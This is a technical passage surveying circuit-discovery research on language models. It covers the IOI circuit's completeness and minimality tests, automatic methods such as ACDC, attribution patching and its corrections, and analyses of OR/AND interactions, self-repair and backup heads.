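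Completeness is meant to catch missing parts. If either of two routes is enough for the answer (an OR gate), a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if researchers knock out that route in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works through the other. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gaps between circuit and model were small when they removed random subsets or whole groups. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which they added heads to the removed set K one at a time to widen the gap. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's normal logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't tell from them what the circuit lacked.

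The circuit did better on minimality. Heads in a group can compensate for one another's removal, so the test first removes a set K of other heads, then measures how much the remaining head changes the logit difference. For example, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24 with all four S-inhibition heads removed, and restoring 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01. For some choice of K, every head had an effect of at least 1% of the full logit difference. That threshold is low, and some heads barely met it. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 each changed the logit difference by 0.04.

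A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness wasn't enough. Wang and colleagues built a circuit of 13 heads with no backup or negative name movers. Its gap to the full model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete, although the search for bad cases found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

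Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is decent evidence that the account is at least partly right, though they acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

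### Other manual circuits

Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the IOI circuit "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model. More followed in 2023. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small picks a later year to complete a span of years, such as the dates of a war that began in 1741. Their counterfactual changed the first year's last two digits to "01", which makes almost any ending acceptable.

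They treated MLPs as separate nodes, whereas Wang and colleagues had let a head's "direct" effect pass through them. The MLPs turned out to do most of the computation. Attention heads bring the starting year to the end of the prompt, and the last four MLPs, mainly those in layers 9 and 10, raise the probability of later years. With counterfactual input everywhere outside the circuit, the model still put 72.7 percentage points more probability on valid years than on invalid ones, about 89% of the full model's 81.7. When the circuit received the counterfactual input instead, the difference fell to −36.6 points. Two of the circuit's heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the IOI circuit.

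Heimersheim and Janiak found a third circuit in a smaller transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. If a function takes the arguments "state, size, shape" and its description has already covered "state" and "size", the next argument to describe is "shape".

Later researchers use these circuits as references for judging the output of automatic methods. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, count 963 edges in the IOI circuit, 235 in the greater-than circuit and 24 in the docstring circuit, and use edited versions of these circuits to test whether faithfulness can identify the better of two circuits. If an automatic method finds a head that is not in the IOI reference circuit, the method may be wrong, or the head may be one of the parts that the completeness test suggests the reference lacks.

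IOI remains a standard test case in 2026. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it on GPT-2 small and two newer models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), Adhikari trained very small models on the task and found that a model with two layers and one head per layer can perform about as well as one with several heads. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing IOI: the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and there are published results to compare with.

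The IOI circuit is so well known that an AI agent familiar with the literature can name the right heads without discovering anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups and refers to published accounts of it, though it wrongly credits the original work to the AI company Anthropic. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also question whether researchers should speak of "the IOI circuit" at all, because different prompts and settings can yield different circuits.

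### Why researchers turned to automation

Finding the IOI circuit took manual interpretation as well as patching. After each round of patching, Wang and colleagues had to read attention patterns, guess what the new heads did, and design an experiment to check the guess. They built six datasets just to separate the name signal from the position signal. They still could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLPs contribute. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, suggested a more complicated mechanism, with some heads that affect the output directly but don't attend to the names.

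Simpler behaviours also took several attempts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the textbook account of induction, in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head, on a model with only two attention layers. The account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's predictions over ordinary text, where 0% means doing no better than assuming that these heads don't matter. They inspected the failures and found further routes through other early heads, matching on several recent words instead of one, and a general tendency of one head to repeat earlier words. Adding these to the account raised the figure to 73.5%. They described coming up with hypotheses as labour intensive.

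In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described reliance on manual inspection as a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviour. They noticed that existing studies had all followed the same three steps. Researchers chose a behaviour, with a dataset and a measure for it, decided what to count as a node, and patched repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour didn't need. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step, which left people to choose the task and explain what the remaining components do.

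## Automatic search and gradient estimates

ACDC, the algorithm with which Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step, starts with the whole computation graph and deletes edges. It works backwards from the logits:

1. Take the next node, starting with the logits and moving towards the input.
2. Pick an edge into that node and make it carry its counterfactual value. Leave all earlier deletions in place and run the prompts.
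3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output distribution and the pruned model's. If deleting the edge has raised it by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

The rule for deleting an edge is

D(full model, circuit without the edge) − D(full model, circuit with the edge) < τ

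where D is the average KL divergence over the prompts. The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. Ten thousand deletions that each add 0.001 would all pass a threshold of 0.01 and together add 10.

Each test starts from the partly pruned circuit, so ACDC can detect that an edge has become important because another was removed. At an OR gate, where either of two edges is enough, ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other.

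On the greater-than task, one run kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and all 68 belong to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. On IOI, a run on 50 prompts kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit, but none was a negative name mover. Those heads appeared only when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold until 443 edges remained, and by then the circuit also included heads that the manual one lacks, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

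Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC at many thresholds and scored how well it separated the edges of the manual circuits from all other edges. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Task | Threshold on KL divergence | Threshold on the task's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The circuit ACDC finds depends on the metric. KL divergence rises whenever the output changes, whether or not the change favors the right answer. The logit difference improves when ACDC deletes a component that works against the right answer, so ACDC always removes negative heads under this metric. The type of ablation also matters. In two toy transformers with planted circuits, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation but not with counterfactual values.

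The nine-head IOI run took eight minutes on one A100 GPU, but it was simplified because it didn't separate each head's query, key and value. Some runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. The tests must run one after another because each depends on the deletions before it.

### Why nobody tries every circuit

ACDC never restores an edge it has deleted, so it can miss the smallest faithful circuit. Testing every possible circuit would avoid this, but the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small have about 10⁴⁷ subsets, and the number of subsets of its edges has 9,781 digits.

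Even when there are a huge number of candidate circuits, a clever algorithm might find the right one while skipping nearly all the others. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether such an algorithm can exist. One problem they considered is finding at most *u* neurons in an MLP that, on their own, give the same output as the whole network on one input. They proved that this is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time in the size of the network. Finding a small set of neurons to patch is also NP-complete, and finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder.

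Accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest doesn't make the search tractable in general. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out efficient algorithms that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and efficient algorithms that can get within whatever percentage of its size the user chooses. Limiting the network's depth doesn't remove the difficulty either.

These are worst-case results about single neurons in MLPs. Trained language models might have some regular structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also identified an easier problem that is always feasible, which is to find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break the circuit. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put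 the last one back. The result may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to this problem, which would explain why its circuits can work without being minimal.

### From patching to a gradient

Since an exact search is out of reach, most methods score each component separately and keep the highest scores. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all of these scores at once. Let M(a) be the logit difference as a function of one component's activation *a*, with everything else about the prompt fixed, and let *a′* be the activation on the counterfactual prompt. Exact patching measures M(a′) − M(a). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function M with a straight line that has the same slope at *a*:

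M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The estimated effect of the patch is therefore

(a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

For each number in the activation, the gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as that number increases. Suppose a head's output is (0.5, 1.0) on the original prompt and (0.1, 1.2) on the counterfactual, and the gradient is (2, −1). The estimate is −0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = −1.0, so the patch should lower the logit difference by about 1. A single backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradients for every component. Researchers take the gradient on the original prompt to estimate noising and on the counterfactual prompt to estimate denoising.

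*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the method to edges, as edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of an edge from node *u* to node *v* is the change in *u*'s output times the gradient with respect to *v*'s input. A node's input is the sum of what its incoming edges carry, so all of those edges share one gradient. The nodes of GPT-2 small have 445 inputs: three for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLPs, and one for the logits. One backward pass gives all 445 gradients, and each of the 32,491 edge scores is then a simple product. EAP ranks the edges by the size of their scores, and the researcher chooses how many to keep.

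EAP matched the manual circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks (IOI, greater-than and docstring), while ACDC with KL divergence did best on the third. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the patching effects that ACDC measures exactly, and the approximation is poor. On the docstring task, EAP's estimates correlated weakly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. But inaccurate scores can still produce a useful ranking if the circuit's edges stand out. On IOI, only six edges outside the manual circuit had an absolute score above 0.25.

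Syed and colleagues investigated where the estimates fail by gradually moving the value on an edge from original to counterfactual. In the worst cases they examined, which were edges from the embeddings, the logit difference flattened out, so the slope at the start exaggerated the full effect. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, a combination that beat EAP alone on the docstring task.

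### When the gradient is zero

A gradient can also miss an effect completely. Suppose the logit difference depends on one activation *x* as

M(x) = 4 × min(x, 1)

Suppose the logit difference rises with an activation *x* until *x* = 1 and is flat after that. If *x* is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, patching lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, a change of −4. But the gradient at *x* = 2 is 0, so attribution patching estimates a change of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. Starting from the counterfactual prompt is no more accurate, because the gradient there is 4 and the estimate is 2 × 4 = 8, twice the true change of 4 in that direction.

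Integrated gradients, a method from earlier work on identifying which input words matter to a model, averages the gradient at several points between the two values. With five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the gradients are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.6, so the estimate is −2 × 1.6 = −3.2. With more steps, the average approaches 2 and the estimate approaches −4, because the total change equals the average gradient times the difference between the two values.

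Hanna and colleagues combined this with EAP to make EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × (sum over k = 1 to m of the gradient at *v*'s input, on blend k)

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of node *u* on the original and counterfactual prompts, and blend k is k/m of the way from the counterfactual embeddings to the original ones, with m = 5. The blends don't correspond to real text. Activations inside the model also don't move in a straight line when the embeddings do, so EAP-IG's scores for inner edges don't converge on the exact effect, unlike in the example with one activation.

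Averaging gradients over the blends also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the measure. EAP can't rank edges with KL divergence because it takes the gradient on the original prompt, where the unpatched model's divergence from itself is 0. This is the minimum, so the gradient is 0 for every edge. On the blends, the gradient is generally not zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six. The gap in faithfulness was about 0.1 for small greater-than circuits and at least 0.2 for naming a capital's country. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had selected many heads with no incoming edges, and removing these heads left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. EAP had also missed the edge from the embeddings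 to the first MLP, which the model needs and the other methods ranked highly.

Exact patching was clearly better on IOI, where it soon passed 0.8 while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 with the logit difference. On some other tasks, it did no better than EAP-IG. Even a perfect estimate of each edge's separate effect does not guarantee the best set of edges.

EAP-IG agreed with exact patching better than EAP did on roughly the top 50 edges, which would explain its advantage. Its total error was not consistently lower than EAP's, and over all edges EAP's ranking was closer to that of exact patching. But most edges hardly matter, so ranking them correctly does little for the circuit.

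### What the methods cost

The differences in cost are much larger than the differences in quality. For one pair of prompts, with Z the number of steps:

| Method | Runs of the model | GPT-2 small, Z = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 2 forward, plus 1 for each edge | 32,493 forward |
| ACDC | About 1 forward for each edge, in sequence | About 32,500 forward |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
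| EAP-IG on inputs | About Z forward and Z backward | About 5 of each |
| EAP-IG on activations | About Z × number of layers, forward and backward | About 60 of each |

ACDC tests each edge once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. This contradicts Syed and colleagues' claim that the compute ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

The version of EAP-IG on activations blends node outputs instead of embeddings. Blending the outputs of one layer changes what every later layer receives, so each layer needs its own set of runs. The advantage is that the activation moves in a straight line, as in the example above. Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly, which favours blending the embeddings because it needs fewer runs.

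### Where the remaining error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with exact patching in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of exact effects. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4.11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th.

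The largest term that the straight-line estimate leaves out is

½ δᵀHδ

where δ is a′ − a and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M. It measures how much the slope changes in the direction of the patch. One might expect this curvature to come from the patched neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found instead that it comes mainly from the layers after it. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, with almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.04). A correction based on the neuron alone produced errors above 750%.

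Adding the full term reduced the error on IOI in GPT-2 small from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. But with a single step, the correction can overshoot. On IOI in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. The correction also doesn't help at a point that is flat in every direction, like x = 2 in the earlier example, because the second derivative is zero there too.

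The computation required is a bigger problem. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for a one-step correction and ten for a five-step correction. Patching the head directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Their work is therefore more useful for explaining why the estimates fail than for scoring heads.

### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching (RelP), which needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. Both methods multiply the change in activation by a coefficient, but RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among its components by working backwards one layer at a time.

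The backward pass treats some input-dependent quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the factor by which a normalisation layer rescales the residual stream. An activation function such as GELU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP treats that factor as a constant too. Where a model multiplies two signals, RelP gives half of the credit to each.

This replaces the slope at a point with the ratio of output to input. In the earlier example, M(2) / 2 = 2, so the estimate for a patch from 2 to 0 is −2 × 2 = −4, which is exact. But for a patch from 2 to 1, the estimate is −2 while the true change is 0, which the ordinary gradient would have predicted. RelP's rules are in general no more exact than a gradient, but they avoid some common failures, such as a slope that is zero or very noisy.

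Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. RelP agreed with exact patching more closely than attribution patching did, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The difference was largest for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. In a separate test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP produced circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

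Because the rule for attention holds the attention weights constant, the score leaves out any effect that a component has by changing where later heads attend. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work this way.

The softmax function makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so when one position loses attention, the others gain it. If two positions carry the same information, a small change in attention to one barely affects the output, so the gradient is small even though the information matters. GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, allows for such interactions by changing how the gradient passes back through the softmax and the normalisation layers.

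Zhang and Wang found that GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching for individual heads on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. The exception was greater-than in the same model, where GIM's error was 41% and attribution patching's was 44%. Zhang and Wang were promoting a rival method, but they acknowledge that GIM is designed to find faithful circuits made of edges, which is what MIB measures, rather than to estimate the effects of single heads accurately. A method can be worse at one and better at the other, as EAP-IG's rankings also suggest.

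### Correcting estimates with a few exact patches

The obvious way to combine the two approaches is to estimate every effect with gradients and then measure the largest ones exactly by patching. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) proposes using some of those exact measurements to improve the other estimates too. Its method, GUIDED-AP, relies on the estimates for many components being wrong in the same direction on a given prompt.

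For the MLP neurons in one layer, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch a few from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error in this sample and add it to the estimate of every neuron that has not been patched.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates.

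With 256 exact patches per layer, GUIDED-AP had 17 to 26% less error in Gemma-2-9B, and 14 to 18% less in Qwen3-32B, than a method that used the same computing time only on the largest estimates. A sample of 32 or 64 neurons gave most of the gain, but it has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error in Gemma-2-9B almost doubled on IOI and subject-verb agreement.

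How much time this saves depends on the task. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, reducing the average error to 1% of the total effect without the correction took 2,416 exact patches per layer, or 16.4 seconds, while GUIDED-AP got below 1% in 2.1 seconds. On subject-verb agreement, 32 exact patches of the largest estimates were enough and took a third as long as GUIDED-AP. On factual recall, GUIDED-AP only reduced the error to 1.2%.

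Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the simpler one is enough for someone who only wants a short list of candidates. The correction matters more for measuring the sizes of many small effects.

Errors also tend to recur across prompts for the same task, so Zhang and colleagues tried learning a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts. This reduced the error in estimates of a head's average effect on factual recall by 75 to 79% in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without any exact patches on the new prompts. But the correction raised the error by 52% on IOI in one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect that the heads and prompts they measured were unrepresentative. Where the correction did help, they estimate that it must be used on 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as learning it required.

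Even perfectly corrected scores measure the effect of changing one component while the others respond normally, whereas a circuit test ablates thousands of edges together. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate scores for separate components don't imply that a circuit built from them will be faithful.

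## Why scoring components one at a time fails

Scores for single components predict how a circuit will do in a faithfulness test only if the components don't interact.

Take two components, A and B, that both feed a later node. Suppose the logit difference is 4 when this node is fully on and 0 when it is off, and the two prompts differ in no other way. In an OR gate, either input is enough to turn the node on. In an AND gate, the node needs both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes a share of its own, here 2. Patching changes the logit difference by these amounts:

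| Gate | Noising A or B alone | Noising both | Denoising A or B alone | Denoising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| ADDER | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

At the OR gate, the two noising scores add up to 0, although removing both inputs destroys the behaviour. At the AND gate, they add up to 8, twice the effect of removing both inputs. Denoising makes the opposite errors. The individual scores add up to the joint effect only at the ADDER gate.

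Testing pairs would expose both gates, but GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of components (attention heads and MLPs) and about 528 million pairs of edges. A gate can also have more than two inputs.

### Missed causes

Philosophers have long studied the problem that OR gates pose. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that patching relies on a counterfactual theory of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this definition neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle had hers missed, they call it preemption. The backup heads in the IOI circuit correspond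 to Billy's rock in this second case.

When one component backs up another, ablating the first changes the output only if the backup doesn't fully make up for the loss. Mueller says that ablating single components will find the component that acts first but not its backup. If the backup is perfect, this method misses both, just as a bottle still breaks without the first rock if a second rock would have hit it.

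Counterfactual dependence is also not always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a component can influence a later component that matters to the output and still have little effect on the output itself. A method that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output will then drop steps that help explain how the model computes its answer.

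Mueller argues that the omissions may be biased towards certain kinds of information, because models may store those kinds more redundantly than others. That would make the omissions harder to accept in exchange for a manageable search. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where several causes of one effect usually just add up. There was already evidence of preemption.

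### How much a model repairs

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let later layers respond.

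For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because an ablation may also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. To explain the gap, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer and measured the direct effects of all the later layers again. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation.

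In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that contributes 1.0 to the answer could therefore get an ablation score of only 0.3. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the recovery came from MLPs suppressing the answer less, rather than from other components replacing the ablated layer's contribution.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident and so rewards robustness, but they didn't test this.

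### The interaction inside a patching score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a paper with the same lead author as *Slaying the Hydra*, give the gap between noising and denoising a name and a formula. In the notation used earlier for the two scores:

noising (NIE) = denoising (PIE) + INT

INT = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′, M(a′))

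INT, the interaction effect, measures how much the effect of component *M* depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the original or the counterfactual prompt. In the table, INT is −4 for OR, +4 for AND and 0 for ADDER. The equation is true by definition, so what matters is when INT is large.

The residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers combine what *M* writes with what bypasses it. If those layers only added the two effects, INT would be 0. Otherwise, INT can't exceed the product of three quantities: how much changing the prompt changes *M*'s output, how much it changes everything that bypasses *M*, and the maximum curvature of the later layers.

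How closely noising and denoising agree therefore depends heavily on the choice of counterfactual. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ in one word, the two methods ranked the attention heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the names' roles, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

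With unrelated names, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Six heads from the IOI circuit show how far the two scores can differ:

| Head | Group | Denoising (rank of 144) | INT | Noising (rank of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 | 0.11 (20) |
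| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 | 1.21 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 | 1.08 (2) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 | −1.25 (144) |

Noising ranks head 9.6, one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output, third from the bottom, as if it harmed the task. Denoising ranks it second but misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Restoring one of those heads on a prompt with no repeated name has no effect, because the other heads it works with still have their counterfactual values.

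The two rankings can agree and still be wrong. With the swapped names, INT was small and the rankings were similar, but noising would still have left all four induction heads out of the top 26.

### Interactions within a set

When researchers noise a whole set of components, there is a further kind of interaction, between its members:

effect of noising the set = sum of the single noising effects + sum of the cross-interactions

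There is one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. For a pair, it is the joint effect minus the two single effects, which is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 for the OR gate and 4 − 4 − 4 = −4 for the AND gate. (The signs are the reverse of those for INT.)

These terms can be large enough to reverse the sign of an effect. Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact, since noising them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is noised, they push the model towards the wrong name, and noising them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

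Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found an overlap that earlier work had missed in the greater-than circuit. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered their measure by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate drops.

Cross-interactions were large for some backup heads and near zero for others. With the name movers removed, the noising effect of 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But of the four backups that behave most like name movers, only 10.6 changed noticeably, rising by about 0.10, while 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 changed by less than 0.02. All four have a negative INT, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe as the pattern of backup compensation. A single head's INT therefore can't show which heads stand in for which, and identifying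 them still requires experiments on groups of heads.

### Sorting edges into gates

Chen and colleagues classify edges by running a discovery method once with noising and once with denoising, then comparing the two circuits. An edge found only by noising counts as part of an AND gate, one found only by denoising as part of an OR gate, and one found by both as part of an ADDER gate.

Methods also differ in which edges they miss. With noising, EAP finds neither edge of an OR gate, because it scores each edge while the other is intact. Changing one edge then doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. ACDC keeps one of the two edges because it has already deleted the other by the time it tests that one.

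On IOI in GPT-2 small, the sorted edges behaved roughly as expected from their labels. Removing one OR edge into a node had little effect on the output. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing a second ADDER edge added much more damage. The AND edges usually came from heads with different functions, such as the duplicate token and previous token heads that feed an induction head. The OR edges into a node mostly came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

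Chen and colleagues then built circuits from the sum of both scores and compared them with noising circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on IOI, greater-than and a grammatical agreement task. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing the noising circuit, which suggests that it left fewer alternative routes. The difference was largest for EAP. When they kept only the circuit, the combined version was about as faithful as the noising version, except with EAP, where it was clearly more faithful. They acknowledge that it is hard to show that their circuits are superior without a general gain in faithfulness.

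The classification assumes that the noising and denoising circuits have the same number of edges. If one is much bigger, it will contain ADDER edges that the other lacks, and these will be mislabeled. But equal sizes force the number of AND edges to match the number of OR edges, whatever the model is like. If both circuits have 100 edges and share 60, there must be 40 of each. The three types also don't cover every relationship. The negative name movers do more harm when the S-inhibition heads are working, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this doesn't fit the AND/OR scheme.

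### Searching for the backups of a known circuit

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ask a narrower question: once a known set of components is gone, which others start to matter? Their method, CoAx, works as follows:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the known set, called the primary set.
3. Ablate each candidate again, on top of the primary set, and measure the further change.
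4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

The method measures the size of a change as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. It therefore needs prompts but no correct answers. It also captures the combined effect of all of a candidate's interactions with the primary set, without testing each subset. Scoring the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small takes 283 ablated runs per prompt. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

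Gong and colleagues prove that the comparison can be necessary. In the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score based on those three can distinguish them. The proof doesn't rule out distinguishing them by denoising, which starts from a different prompt.

In a test on IOI, the three name movers were the primary set and the eight published backup heads were the target. CoAx scored 0.941, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ablating single heads in the intact model scored 0.603, and measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored 0.758. Comparing gradient scores before and after the removal scored 0.938, nearly matching CoAx, so most of the gain comes from the before-and-after comparison.

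CoAx's ranking has errors near the top despite its high overall score. Only four of the eight published backups were among its first eight heads, and about six were in the first 20. Wang and colleagues had found the published backups by knocking out the name movers, which might have biased the list against methods that look only at the intact model. To check this, Gong and colleagues made a second list of five dormant heads, using only attention patterns and contributions in the intact model. On this list, CoAx scored 0.983, while ablating single heads in the intact model scored 0.444.

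CoAx's top eight heads do appear to repair the model. When the name movers were removed and these eight heads were frozen at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. A circuit without backups responds differently from the full model to losing the name movers, and adding the eight heads to the circuit reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24. But the simpler ranking by effects after removal reduced it to 0.18, so this test doesn't show an advantage for CoAx.

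Evidence beyond IOI is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four groups of heads, CoAx's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head carried out, though the correlation was positive in 11 of the tests. In eight other models, the heads CoAx chose completed an induction circuit better than random heads did, and in five of those models they also beat the next-strongest induction heads.

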